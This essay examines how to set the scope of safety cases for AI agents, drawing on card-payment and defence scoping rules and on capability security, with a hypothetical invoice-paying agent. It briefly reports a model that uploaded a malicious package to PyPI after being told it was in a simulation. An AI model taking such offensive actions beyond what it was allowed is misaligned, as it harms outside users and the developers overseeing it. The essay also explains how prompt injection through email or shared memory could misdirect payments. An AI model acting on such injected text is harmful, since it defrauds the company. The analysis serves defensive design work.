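# Using network segmentation to limit what an agentic AI safety case must cover

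## Safety cases, AI agents and the question of scope

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment, and since 2024 researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to write them for AI. An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, together with software that lets it take actions such as sending an email, changing a database or paying a bill. This makes a safety case harder to write, because the writer must decide how much of that software to cover. The scope of a safety case is the set of components, people and processes that it must make claims about, and leaving out the wrong component can invalidate the whole argument.

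### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the top claim, which in the paper's worked sketch is that the system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. Arguments break the top claim into smaller claims that, if all true, imply it. Evidence such as test results and expert reports supports the smaller claims. Scope here means the operating context in which all this holds, namely who can use the system, how, and with which safeguards running. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a system counts as unsafe until the argument persuades a reviewer otherwise.

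Their "scope" includes a list of components, the changes a system may undergo before somebody has to write a new case, and limits such as an expiry date. The list of components is part of the system specification, where it is easy to treat as a formality.

Suppose a clinic gives an AI assistant access to patient records and claims in its safety case that no record can leave the building. The clinic argues that text can get out only through the assistant's reply window, where a filter blocks any reply containing a record unless the reader is a member of staff. Its evidence is a review of the filter's code and ten thousand test conversations without a leak. But the assistant also sends a copy of every conversation to an outside company's error-tracking service, which the safety case omits. Records therefore leave the clinic every day, even though the filter works. Running more test conversations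 would not reveal the problem, because the tests check only the reply window.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a real incident of a related kind. It had been running cybersecurity tests in which it told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic faulted the model as well as the misconfiguration, because the model had clear evidence that its surroundings were real and still took offensive actions when researchers edited the transcript to make that clearer.

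### How the idea reached AI

Safety cases began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Other industries adopted them after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies mostly showed that their products followed set design rules, and critics doubted that this made anyone examine the safety of the whole system.

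*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) describes how a developer might argue that an advanced AI system will not cause a catastrophe. It sorts the possible arguments into four kinds: the system is unable to cause one, outside controls would stop it, the system is trustworthy enough not to, or other AI systems that have earned trust judge it safe. The developer first defines the "macrosystem", a collection of AI models, ordinary software and humans. The developer then names the unacceptable outcomes, justifies any assumptions about the setting, and splits the macrosystem into subsystems. Next, the developer assesses what each subsystem could do alone, and then what several could do together. The second assessment covers cases such as an "infectious jailbreak", text that makes one AI system misbehave and pass the same text on to others.

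The British government took up the idea the same year. The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* announced a programme of partial "sketches", on the grounds that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. The institute also worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, to produce a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber skills. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a later post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, still listed how to specify the top-level claim as an open problem.

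Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think that the AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one step among many. In AI safety cases, developers mostly argue that they looked for problems at deployment and found none. Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a case into separate pieces, such as one for pretraining alone, because the pieces depend on each other. The same objection applies to agents, since an agent's model, tools and memory could each pass a separate review and still fail in combination.

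Developers' publications in 2026 resemble safety cases to varying degrees, and Anthropic's come closest. Anthropic called its 2025 pilot document a "risk report" because it was not arguing that it had reached a predetermined level of risk. It kept the title for the report of February 2026, the first under the third version of its safety policy. The argument about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) in the *Risk Report* of August 2026 is still structured like a safety case, with eight numbered claims, including that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in that report, a change that Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), linked to the cybersecurity incidents.

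By its own account, OpenAI is further from having safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and offered initial guidelines for training runs. The governance framework OpenAI published in May covers the whole company and explains how its practices fit Californian and European law.

Documents about particular agents are scarcer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agent products, lists only two with a system card written for the agent itself: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A system card is a developer's published account of a system's capabilities and safety.

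No published AI safety case seems to set its scope by which components can connect to which. A search of preprints from June 2025 onward found none, though a single search can miss things and companies do not publish everything they write. The closest work is *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework that begins by listing every tool, interface and resource an agent can access, then adds communication between agents and the resources they share. Its inventory starts from the agent, whereas a connection rule would start from whatever needs protecting and trace back to everything that can reach it, which may include things the agent's owners have never thought of as part of the agent.

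Isolation appears in the AI literature, usually as a safeguard. Clymer and colleagues list it among the control measures a developer can cite to argue that a model could not do harm. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) argues for designing the boundary between an agent and its tools so that a tool's output cannot take over the agent's decisions. Neither paper uses isolation to decide what the safety case may leave out. Clymer and colleagues come closer to a scoping rule when they define the macrosystem to include "whatever components are necessary for the functioning and safety of AI systems". But this definition gives little help in deciding whether to include a component that the agent could do without but that can still change what the agent does.

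### The parts of an agent

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, name the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory as the components of a single agent, and treat access controls and the links between agents as matters of system design. Google's *Focus on Agents* adds the documents an agent retrieves and any auxiliary models, such as safety classifiers. For questions of scope, six parts matter most:

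- The model reads text and produces text, including requests to use a tool.
- Tools are programs that the model can call in order to act, such as a payment interface or a web search.
- Data stores hold the records that the agent reads or changes, such as a database or a mailbox.
- Memory keeps text from one session so that an agent can read it in a later one.
- Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that show other software who is calling and what the caller may do.
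- Subagents are model instances to which another agent delegates part of a task.

A list like this does not show how the parts affect one another. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, mapped 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. They argue that evidence about single components cannot settle whether the whole system is safe, because failures often arise from interactions between the planner, memory, tools, users and other agents. They concede that evidence from deployed agents is scarce, so the argument rests more on how these systems work than on a record of accidents.

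Such a failure can start with prompt injection, in which text in the data an agent reads makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. A model receives both its owner's commands and a stranger's email as text, and Google describes telling them apart reliably as a primary security challenge. If the system has memory, the damage can outlast the session, because an agent can later read malicious text saved there.

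### Systems as graphs

A graph makes these relations easier to follow. Each component is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that the system permits A to pass something to B, such as a request, a record or a piece of text, even if nobody has used that connection in years. Writing to a database gives an arrow from the writer to the database, and reading gives an arrow from the database to the reader. (Network engineers often draw the arrow from the side that opens the connection, so their arrow for a read points the other way.)

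In symbols, the graph is $G = (V, E)$, where $V$ is the set of components and $E$ the set of arrows. Let $Z$ be the group of components that need protecting. A component $u$ outside $Z$ is one step away if $E$ contains an arrow from $u$ to some member of $Z$. It can reach $Z$ if there is a chain

$$u = v_0 \rightarrow v_1 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow v_k \in Z$$

in which every step is an arrow in $E$. Reachability is the existence of such a chain, however long.

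The difference matters in practice because the owner of a protected system controls its list of permitted callers, and so can usually see which callers are one step away. Longer chains depend on arrows that other people control. If a team adds an arrow from the public web to a component at the far end of a chain, everything that can write to the web gains a chain to $Z$, even though nobody has changed the protected system or its list of callers.

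A chain still shows only that an effect could travel. Whether it does depends on what each component passes on. A subagent that forwards the full text of an email can pass on an attacker's instructions. A small program that reads the same email and returns only a number passes on far less, though a wrong number can also do harm.

### The invoice agent

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. When a supplier emails an invoice, one model instance reads the mailbox and reports to another, which looks up the supplier's bank account and the amount owed, then orders the payment. Ten components are involved or nearby.

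| Component | What it does | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Sends money to bank accounts | Takes calls from the planner; accepts tokens from the identity service |
| Supplier ledger | Holds suppliers' bank details and the amounts owed | The planner reads and writes it |
| Planner agent | Decides which invoices to pay | Calls the payment service; reads and writes the ledger and the memory; writes to the log; exchanges text with the email subagent |
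| Email subagent | Reads invoices and reports on them | Reads the inbox; exchanges text with the planner |
| Inbox | Receives mail, including mail from strangers | The email subagent reads it |
| Shared memory | Keeps notes between sessions | The planner and the marketing agent read and write it |
| Marketing agent | Works on advertising for another team | Reads and writes the memory |
| Log server | Keeps a record of the planner's actions | The planner writes to it |
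| Identity service | Issues the planner's tokens | Sends tokens to the planner, which presents them to the payment service |
| Staff wiki | Holds internal pages for employees | None |

Bare acknowledgements, such as a confirmation that a log entry arrived, get no arrow here.

The harm here is company money going to the wrong account. The sensitive zone is the set of components whose misuse or exposure would directly cause that harm. It consists of the payment service and the supplier ledger. The ledger is included because a false account number in it misdirects the next payment even if the payment service works correctly. Of the eight components outside the zone, only the planner can pass anything into it in one step. A stranger's email takes three steps to reach it, going from the inbox to the email subagent, then to the planner, then to the payment service.

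Four rules could decide which of the ten components the safety case has to cover.

- By connection, as in payment-card and defence security standards, a component is in scope if it can reach the sensitive zone, directly or through others, unless someone has shown that segmentation (controls that stop outside components from reaching the zone or affecting its security) keeps it apart.
- By delegated authority, a component is in scope if the effects it can cause, directly or by getting others to act, include an effect on the sensitive zone.
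- By information flow, a component is in scope if information from it can influence what happens in the sensitive zone, or if information from the zone can end up in it.
- By hazard, a component is in scope if it could contribute to a harm that the analysts have named, such as a payment to a fraudster, whether or not any connection leads from it to the zone.

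## Drawing the boundary by network connection

The card-payment industry has worked out the connection rule in detail. Banks and card brands hold businesses that handle card numbers to the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), published by the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC). Most of these businesses own many computers that never touch a card number, so every assessment starts with deciding which ones the standard covers. PCI SSC's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) explains how to do this. The guidance is advisory, so a business may sort its systems another way.

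### In scope until proved separate

The Council advises businesses to assume that everything is in scope until somebody has verified otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the business, as a safety case puts it on the developer. It also makes forgetting a component less dangerous, because leaving one out takes a deliberate decision backed by evidence. A safety case that covers only what its writers think matters would miss the hazards of any component they forgot. Under the Council's approach, the clinic that overlooked its error-tracking service would have had to show that the service was separate from the patient records, and could not have done so.

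A system that connects to the card systems is in scope regardless of its function or the reason for the connection. Attackers will use a connected system whatever its purpose. The Council describes a common pattern in which they break into a system that the business had left out of scope, use it to get into others, and eventually find a path to the card data. It adds that in many breaches, the business had relied on segmentation and learned only afterwards that the controls did not work. The guidance gives no cases or figures to show how common this is.

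The rule has another advantage for AI agents because nobody has to predict how an excluded component will behave. The company with the invoice agent needs to know whether money could be misdirected if the marketing agent wrote something harmful into the shared memory, but it does not need to estimate how likely that is. The likelihood would be much harder to assess, because even the developers of the marketing agent's model cannot fully predict its behavior.

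Drawing the boundary by network connection can bring many systems into scope. PCI DSS does not require segmentation, but the Council strongly recommends it to reduce the scope and cost of the assessment, the work of maintaining controls, and the risk. A business that finds its scope too large can therefore reduce it by building its systems differently, which usually makes the card data safer as well.

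### How the card-payment rules sort a system

The Council describes three categories.

| Category | What puts a system there | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cardholder data environment | It stores, processes or transmits card data, or shares a network segment with a system that does | A payment server; an unrelated printer on the same segment |
| Connected-to or security-impacting | It can reach the environment directly or through another system, can affect the environment's security, provides security services to it, supports a PCI DSS requirement, or separates it from other networks | A login server, a patch server, a time server, an audit log server, a firewall |
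| Out of scope | It meets none of the conditions above, and cannot reach the environment or affect its security through an in-scope system | An office computer behind tested controls |

A business works down the table from the top. A system is in scope if it meets any one of the conditions for inclusion, and out of scope only if it meets every condition for exclusion. On a flat network, which has no internal barriers, one machine that handles card data brings every other machine into scope.

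The middle category includes systems that support a PCI DSS requirement, such as an audit log server, even though that server may never receive a card number or send anything to the card systems. Not every requirement applies to every system in scope, because the requirements depend on a system's function and location. The public internet is out of scope because no business could assess it, but a business must still protect its own systems from it.

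A firewall can take a network out of scope only if it blocks every connection between that network and the card environment. Suppose a firewall lets a few designated office computers into the card environment through approved ports and blocks everything else. The firewall makes those computers' connections safer, but the computers remain in scope because they still connect. If the same firewall completely blocks a second network, that network can be left out of scope.

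Under the strictest condition for exclusion, a business may leave a system out of scope only if that system could not affect the security of the card environment even if an attacker had administrative access to it, which in practice means full control. Careful maintenance of the system therefore does not help justify excluding it. The Council treats all out-of-scope systems as untrusted because nobody has checked them, so all the evidence must concern the barrier between them and the card data.

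### Where scope stops along a chain

The Council's guidance lets some computers stay out of scope even though they connect indirectly to the card data. Its example has three zones: the corporate network, shared services (such as login, backup and software updates), and the card environment. The shared services connect to the card environment and are fully in scope. The corporate computers connect to the shared services, but they may stay out of scope if controls prevent them from using those services as a path to the card environment. If scope spread along every chain of connections, segmentation would achieve little in most offices, because ordinary computers and card systems often use the same login server, which indirectly connects almost any desk to the card data.

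Several controls do this together in the example:

- Firewalls block every connection attempt from the corporate network to the card environment.
- Corporate computers can reach the shared services only through designated ports and for a business need, so a workstation can send the login server login traffic and nothing else.
- The accounts that people use to reach the shared services from the corporate network have no access to the card environment.
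- Administrators can manage the shared services only from within the shared-services network, and need more than one form of identification to go on into the card environment.

The business must test the controls at least once a year, and a company that provides payment services to others must hire testers to attack the barrier (a penetration test) every six months. The standard of proof is "reasonable assurance" that an outsider cannot get through, which leaves room for an assessor's judgement. The business decides its own scope and documents how it did so, and the assessor must confirm that the decision is sound.

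In the notation of the graph $G = (V, E)$, let $B$ be the set of components that tested controls prevent outsiders from using as a path. A component $u$ outside the sensitive zone $Z$ is in scope by connection if there is a chain

$$u = v_0 \rightarrow v_1 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow v_k \in Z \quad \text{with} \quad v_1, \dots, v_{k-1} \notin B.$$

When $k = 1$, nothing lies between $u$ and the zone, so a direct connection always puts $u$ in scope. The formula simplifies the Council's rule in two ways. First, it treats membership of $B$ as fixed, although a real control may block one outsider from using a component but let another use it. Second, it covers only effects that travel into the card environment, whereas the Council also counts outbound connections because card data can leak. Separately, security-impacting systems are in scope regardless of their chains of connections.

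Most of the controls the Council suggests for the middle of a chain restrict who can connect or log in. They work well for a login server, which returns the same few kinds of response to every computer that connects. An office computer that can only check whether a password is correct is unlikely to be able to make the login server do anything in the card environment.

A second example in the guidance shows a computer that segmentation does not take out of scope. An administrator manages the card systems from a workstation on the corporate network. The workstation can reach the card environment only through a jump box, a hardened computer that controls access. The administrator needs a physical token or something similar to log in to the jump box, uses separate accounts for the jump box and the card systems, and never stores card data on the workstation. Other tools prevent card data from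 travelling back to the jump box. The workstation is still fully in scope, because these controls protect an intended path to the card systems without closing it. The other computers on the corporate network can still stay out of scope.

### Connections that last a second

Cloud computing made it harder to tell which systems are connected. Cloud companies let customers upload code that runs only when an event triggers it. The cloud company then creates a small computing environment, opens the network connections the customer has specified, and runs the code. Because the environment is temporary, for most of the day there may be no running machine or open connection to detect.

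Under PCI SSC's *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024), a function is in scope if its settings allow it to connect to the card environment, even when it is not running. The same reasoning applies to AI agents that start subagents on demand. If the planner could create a subagent with access to the payment service, that subagent would count as connected to that service even before it exists.

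The 2024 guidance also covers zero-trust networks, in which no person or machine gains trust from its location. Software checks each request against a policy before letting it reach a resource. On an older network, everything in the same segment as card data is in scope. Under zero trust, the boundary can run around a single device or even a single process on it, so a business could in principle leave a component out of scope even if it shares a machine with the card data.

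The business still has to show that the finer boundary works. PCI SSC tells testers to check that an intruder cannot move between parts of the network, and to attack the policies themselves as well as scan for open ports. Because policies may change often, it recommends testing continuously. It warns that a simple edit to a cloud network's configuration code can accidentally remove a segmentation control, and that a move to zero trust may need extra controls until it is complete.

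One design in this guidance comes close to what an agent's builders might want. A proxy, a program that receives requests and passes on only the permitted ones, stands just outside the card environment. It ends each incoming connection and opens a new one. The proxy is in scope, but the systems that use it can be out of scope, provided that no card data passes through and that the proxy prevents those systems from affecting the card environment's security, even indirectly. They can be excluded only because they can get so little through the proxy, whereas a jump box, which also stands between an outside computer and the card systems, gives its user a working session on the inside.

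### Systems that could handle the data but should not

The US Department of Defense's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a scheme for contractors that protects "controlled unclassified information", which is government information that is sensitive but not secret. DoD's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) sorts a contractor's equipment into five categories. The categories in scope include equipment that handles the information and equipment that protects it. They also include specialised equipment that the contractor cannot fully secure, such as factory machinery, but only its paperwork is reviewed. Equipment is out of scope if it cannot handle the information, is separate from it and does not protect it.

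The remaining category, "contractor risk managed assets", has no counterpart among the Council's three. It covers assets that "can, but are not intended to," handle the protected information, because the contractor has policies and procedures against it. The contractor does not have to separate these assets from the rest, but it must list them in its inventory, show them on its network diagram and describe how it manages them. If the description is good enough, the assessor normally looks no further. If something raises questions, the assessor may make a limited check, which must not add materially to the length or cost of the assessment.

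This arrangement is sensible for an office laptop whose user has instructions not to open certain files, but it works poorly for an AI agent. A prompt instruction not to change bank details is also a policy about how the agent should use access it already has, and prompt injection can make the agent disregard it. DoD relies less on intentions when it wants stronger protection. Its *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 3* (2024) moves assets like the laptop into the same category as equipment that does handle the information, and assessors check them against all the Level 3 requirements.

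CMMC and PCI DSS also differ on whether a computer used to work remotely on a protected system is in scope. With a remote desktop, the user's computer displays a desktop running elsewhere and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. Under CMMC Levels 2 and 3, that computer is out of scope if its settings allow no protected information through beyond the keyboard, video and mouse signals. Under PCI DSS, the remote administrator's workstation in the Council's example is fully in scope, even though it stores no card data.

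The schemes disagree because they use different criteria. CMMC scoping depends mainly on where information is stored, processed or sent, and a picture on a screen does not count. The Council also considers what a machine could do to the card environment. Malicious software on a remote-desktop user's computer could type the same commands as the user. The Council's approach is better for the invoice agent, where the harm is a payment to the wrong account, because a few keystrokes are enough to enter a fraudster's account number. The comparison is slightly unfair to CMMC, since an administrator has more power than most remote-desktop users. But the Council's middle category includes anything that can reach the card environment through another system, so an ordinary user's computer would usually be in scope too.

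### Zones with different levels of protection

Both schemes separate what is in scope from what is out of scope, although neither treats everything in scope alike. Industrial plants use a more graduated method, set out in IEC 62443-3-2, a standard for securing the computers that run factories, power stations and similar sites. In the American edition, published by the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2020), the method has five steps. The owner defines the system under consideration, divides it into zones and conduits, assesses the risk of each, sets a target security level for each, and documents the security requirements. A conduit is a group of communication channels that share security requirements and connect two or more zones.

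The company with the invoice agent might put the payment service and the ledger in a zone with a high target level, the planner and the identity service in another, and the inbox and email subagent in a third with a lower target. The exchange of text between the email subagent and the planner would then be a conduit, with its own risk assessment and requirements. This is useful because the exchange is the dangerous part of that area of the system, and a list of components in and out of scope would not include it.

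The method can also place a component that matters only a little, such as the marketing agent, in a zone with modest requirements, whereas PCI DSS treats it as either in or out of scope. Safety engineers similarly grade equipment by how much harm its failure could contribute to. But someone has to assess the risks before setting the levels, which requires the judgement about likely behaviour that the Council's rule avoids. The zones also cover only the system that the owner defined in the first step, so if the owner forgot to include the marketing agent then, it would not be in any zone.

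### The rule applied to the invoice agent

The Council's rule can be applied to the invoice agent by replacing the cardholder data environment with the sensitive zone, and stolen card data with misdirected money. The results below assume that the company's network permits only the connections described earlier. If all ten components ran on a flat network, they would all be in scope.

| Component | In scope? | Reason |
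|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Yes | Part of the sensitive zone |
| Supplier ledger | Yes | Part of the sensitive zone |
| Planner agent | Yes | Connects directly to both |
| Identity service | Yes | Provides authentication to the payment service |
| Log server | Yes | Stores the audit log |
| Email subagent | Depends on the planner | Exchanges text with the planner |
| Inbox | Depends on the planner | Reaches the planner through the email subagent |
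| Shared memory | Depends on the planner | The planner reads it |
| Marketing agent | Depends on the planner | Reaches the planner through the memory |
| Staff wiki | No | Has no connection to any of the others |

The identity service would be in scope even if the planner ignored everything it received, because an attacker who controlled the service could issue tokens in the planner's name. The log server is also in scope, although the formula above would leave it out because no arrow leads from it to anything. The company would use the log to discover a wrong payment, and an attacker who could edit the log could hide one.

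Every chain from the four uncertain components to the money passes through the planner. Under the Council's rule, these components can stay out of the safety case only if tested controls stop outsiders from using the planner as a path, and the tester has to assume that the attacker fully controls the component being tested. For the shared memory, the tester has to assume that an attacker can write any note, and show that no note would cause a payment to the wrong account. The safety case therefore covers five to nine components, depending on what the company can prove about the planner.

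Whether tests of the model itself could ever supply that proof is a separate and difficult question, which the company can avoid by changing the design. Suppose the email subagent could no longer send free text to the planner, and a small program passed on only an invoice number after checking that it matched an unpaid invoice in the ledger. The planner would look up the account and the amount in the ledger, as it already does. An attacker who controlled the email subagent could then influence which genuine debt the company paid next, but could not give the planner a false account number. The safety case could exclude the email subagent and the inbox, but would have to include the small program.

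The memory would need a separate fix, since the planner reads the notes in it as free text. The marketing agent is easier to deal with, because the company could give it its own memory. That would remove the only chain from the marketing agent to the money, so the company could leave that agent out of the safety case without proving anything about the planner.

A similar program between the planner and the payment service would help much less. The 2024 guidance allows a proxy to take its users out of scope only if they cannot affect the security of the systems behind it, and the planner's job is to order payments. The program could refuse any payment to an account that is not in the ledger. But the planner can also write to the ledger, so an attacker who controlled the planner could add a false account and then order a payment to it.

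### The agent as a possible insider

PCI SSC now offers high-level principles for AI in payment systems, all advisory except a reminder that AI systems must comply with the PCI requirements that already apply to them. Under these principles, an AI system should have access only to the systems and information it needs. It should have its own credentials, which people can track and revoke, and it should not give management-level approvals, because it cannot take responsibility for them. Businesses should control its inputs and filter its outputs to guard against prompt injection and, in payment systems, against attempts to make fraudulent payments. The Council does not require businesses to segment their AI systems, but says that isolating them at the network, machine or software container level can reduce the risk.

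The most important principle for scope is the Council's recommendation that businesses consider an AI system a potential "malicious insider" when they analyse threats and rehearse their response to incidents. The attackers in the segmentation guidance start outside a barrier and have to get through it, whereas an insider already has a valid login and permitted connections and does harm by using them.

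The Council does not connect this principle to scoping, but it limits what a company can leave out of scope. A company that treats the planner as a possible insider cannot also rely on the planner's good judgement to keep the inbox out of scope. On this reading, the email subagent, inbox, memory and marketing agent are all in scope by default, and the company can exclude each one only if a control outside the planner blocks the path to it.

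The Council's newer guidance, *Security Considerations for AI Systems*, published in October 2026, is also advisory and supports the same approach. Pogorelec (2026), in *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions*, reported that the Council wants businesses to enforce access restrictions through independent controls, such as identity-management policies and network isolation. It also wants them to test their safeguards, including by deliberately trying to get around the restrictions, before they begin extensive testing of whether the system does its job.

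The Council also advises against giving one AI system access to sensitive data, the means to communicate with the outside world and unrestricted input from untrusted sources all at once. Where a task needs all three, it recommends dividing the work among agents with different permissions. The invoice agent follows this advice in part, because the email subagent reads strangers' messages and has no access to the payment service. But the subagent's free-text reports can carry a stranger's instructions to the planner. To take the email subagent out of scope, the company would have to control what passes between the agents as well as what each can do by itself.

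Pogorelec reported that, for agents with access to unencrypted card data, the Council calls for explicit human approval of any action that involves the data. A clerk who approved every payment would be a control outside the planner, and could in principle block the path from all four uncertain components. The Council warns, however, that people who trust an AI system too much overlook its mistakes. The clerk's effectiveness also depends on what the approval screen shows. The clerk can catch a false account number if the screen shows the supplier's original bank details from a record that the planner cannot change, but not if it shows only the planner's summary.

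## Drawing the boundary by delegated authority

The connection rule treats two connections alike even if one can move money and the other can only add a line to a file. The authority rule draws the boundary based on the effects a component can cause, whatever network it sits on. The ideas behind this rule come from capability security, a branch of computer science that began with the shared computers of the 1960s.

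### Capabilities and the confused deputy

In 1966, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described an operating system in which each running program held a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. Even if a program knows that a file exists, it cannot open the file unless it has been given a capability for it.

Most operating systems work differently. They grant rights to user accounts, and any program that a user starts can use all of that user's rights. Security researchers call this ambient authority, because the program has the rights without anybody handing them over. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file:

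- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file that the user might name.
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open. The program needs no other access to do its job.

An agent that works under an employee's login can open everything the employee can, even though it may need only one mailbox and one folder. The same is true of `cp`, which runs with all of its user's permissions but needs only to read one file and write another.

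Ambient authority can cause harm even when no program is malicious. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. As lecture slides also titled *The Confused Deputy* explain, the compiler had the right to write to the system's billing file because it recorded how much computing each user had consumed. If a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system would confirm that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the bills.

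The compiler was a confused deputy because it used its own rights to do something the user had no right to do. Capabilities prevent this particular mistake. To choose an output file, the user would have to pass the compiler a capability for it, and an ordinary user has no capability for the billing file. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this property "no designation without authority".

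### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish between permission, which is a right to use another component directly, and authority, which is every effect a component can cause, directly or by getting others to act. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) gives the example of a password file. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob does not, but he can send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has authority to change the file. His authority depends on who has which permissions and on how Alice behaves.

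Miller and Shapiro object to an earlier proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with permission to access a compromised resource. The list would leave out anyone who worked through an intermediary, even though adding an intermediary is often good practice.

Of the invoice agent's ten components, only the payment service, the supplier ledger, the planner and the identity service have direct power over payments. An audit of permissions would include only these four.

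Eight components could affect a payment. Four of them are the email subagent, the inbox, the shared memory and the marketing agent, which can all send text to the planner. If the planner acts on that text, whoever wrote it has authority over the company's money. Only the log server and the staff wiki are outside the boundary.

The connection rule included the log server, but an attacker there could only hide a wrong payment, not cause one. The authority rule leaves the server out, which is a weakness if the company depends on the log to get its money back.

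### Two upper bounds

Nobody can calculate a component's exact authority in general, because it depends on what every program along the way will do. But an analyst can calculate an upper bound, a set of effects that includes all the real ones and may include others.

In the capability model, a component can affect others only by sending messages along references that it holds. It can start with a reference, get one by creating a new component, or receive one in a message. For Alice to give Bob a reference to Carol, she must already have references to both of them. Miller and Shapiro sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of components with no connection between them will therefore stay separate, whatever the programs inside them do.

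This makes reachability a valid upper bound on authority. An analyst graphs the current connections, adds every connection that one component could create by introducing two others, and repeats this until none are left to add. If the finished graph has no chain from a component to the sensitive zone, that component cannot affect the zone, whereas a chain shows only that it might.

This bound uses only the arrangement of permissions, so it treats every program as hostile. A tighter bound also uses the known behaviour of some programs. Miller and Shapiro's example is a "data diode", a few lines of code that accept whole numbers from one program and let another program read them. Anyone who reads the code can see that the diode doesn't pass on capabilities or carry messages backwards, but an analysis of the arrangement alone has to assume that it might.

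$$\text{actual authority} \subseteq \text{bound using behaviour} \subseteq \text{bound using arrangement only}$$

Miller describes the actual authority as intractable to calculate and the arrangement-only bound as easy. Both bounds are safe because neither excludes a component that has authority. The arrangement-only bound excludes fewer harmless components than the tighter bound, so the safety case must cover more. The PCI Security Standards Council allows for tested controls in the middle of a chain, which works like the tighter bound because the tests are evidence of how one component behaves.

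The figure of eight components depends on the planner being unable to give its permissions away. Many real tokens are secret strings that work for whoever has them. If the planner copied its token into a log entry, the log server could pay anyone. If it saved the token in the shared memory, the marketing agent would gain direct access to the payment service and would no longer need to influence the planner. The company could prevent both by tying each token to the program that is supposed to use it.

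### Whether a component could gain access later

Permissions change, so a safety case also needs to establish whether a component outside its scope could gain access later. That depends on the system's rules for changing permissions, and Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no algorithm can answer the question for every possible set of rules. They showed that an access-control system can simulate a general-purpose computer so that a permission leaks only if a particular computation finishes, which no algorithm can predict in every case.

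Miller points out that this result shows only that it is easy to design rules with this problem, though people often misread it as applying to every access-control system. In the take-grant model, for example, the rules are few and fixed. A component with a "take" right over another can acquire any right that the other holds, and a component with a "grant" right can pass on its own rights. Jones, Lipton and Snyder showed in 1976 that an algorithm can settle the question for this model in time proportional to the size of the graph.

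This is a reason to keep the delegation rules for agents simple. A company could let its agents start subagents and pass on any part of their own access, and still work out how far that access could spread. If agents or administrators could write arbitrary scripts that grant permissions, there might be no general way to work this out.

### What a graph leaves out

In *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens argue that bounds based only on the graph miss much of what capabilities are for. Programmers often wrap a powerful capability in code that allows only some uses of it. In one of the paper's examples, a ticket dispenser keeps a counter that starts at zero. Untrusted code can access the counter only by calling a function that returns its value and then adds two, so the counter should always be even and never negative.

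The graph does not capture this, because it shows the same chain from the untrusted code to the counter as it would if the code could set the counter to any value. Devriese and colleagues show that the graph rules alone cannot guarantee that the dispenser works, so the problem is not just a difficult proof. They imagine a programming language that obeys all the usual graph rules but has an extra command that extracts the references hidden inside a function. In that language, the untrusted code could take the counter out of the dispenser and change it at will.

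Their remedy is for the analyst to choose which effects are acceptable and prove that every capability given to the untrusted code can have only those effects. A general theorem then guarantees the same for the code as a whole, whatever it does. They prove the theorem for a simplified version of JavaScript and leave a practical tool for such proofs to future work.

The theorem restricts what can count as acceptable. Doing nothing must be acceptable, because nobody can force untrusted code to act. If two actions are acceptable separately, doing one after the other must be acceptable too. A limit on the size of each payment therefore does not limit the total, because the code can make many small payments. To limit the total, the wrapper must record what it has already allowed.

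### A restricted payment capability

Suppose the company replaces the planner's direct access to the payment service with a capability to pay only invoices that a clerk has approved, each below £5,000. The direct access now belongs to a mediator. This is ordinary, checkable code that sits between a model and a resource and decides which requests pass. The planner can send the mediator only an invoice number. The mediator checks that the invoice meets both conditions and that the company has not already paid it. The payment service must stop accepting the planner's old tokens, or the planner could bypass the mediator.

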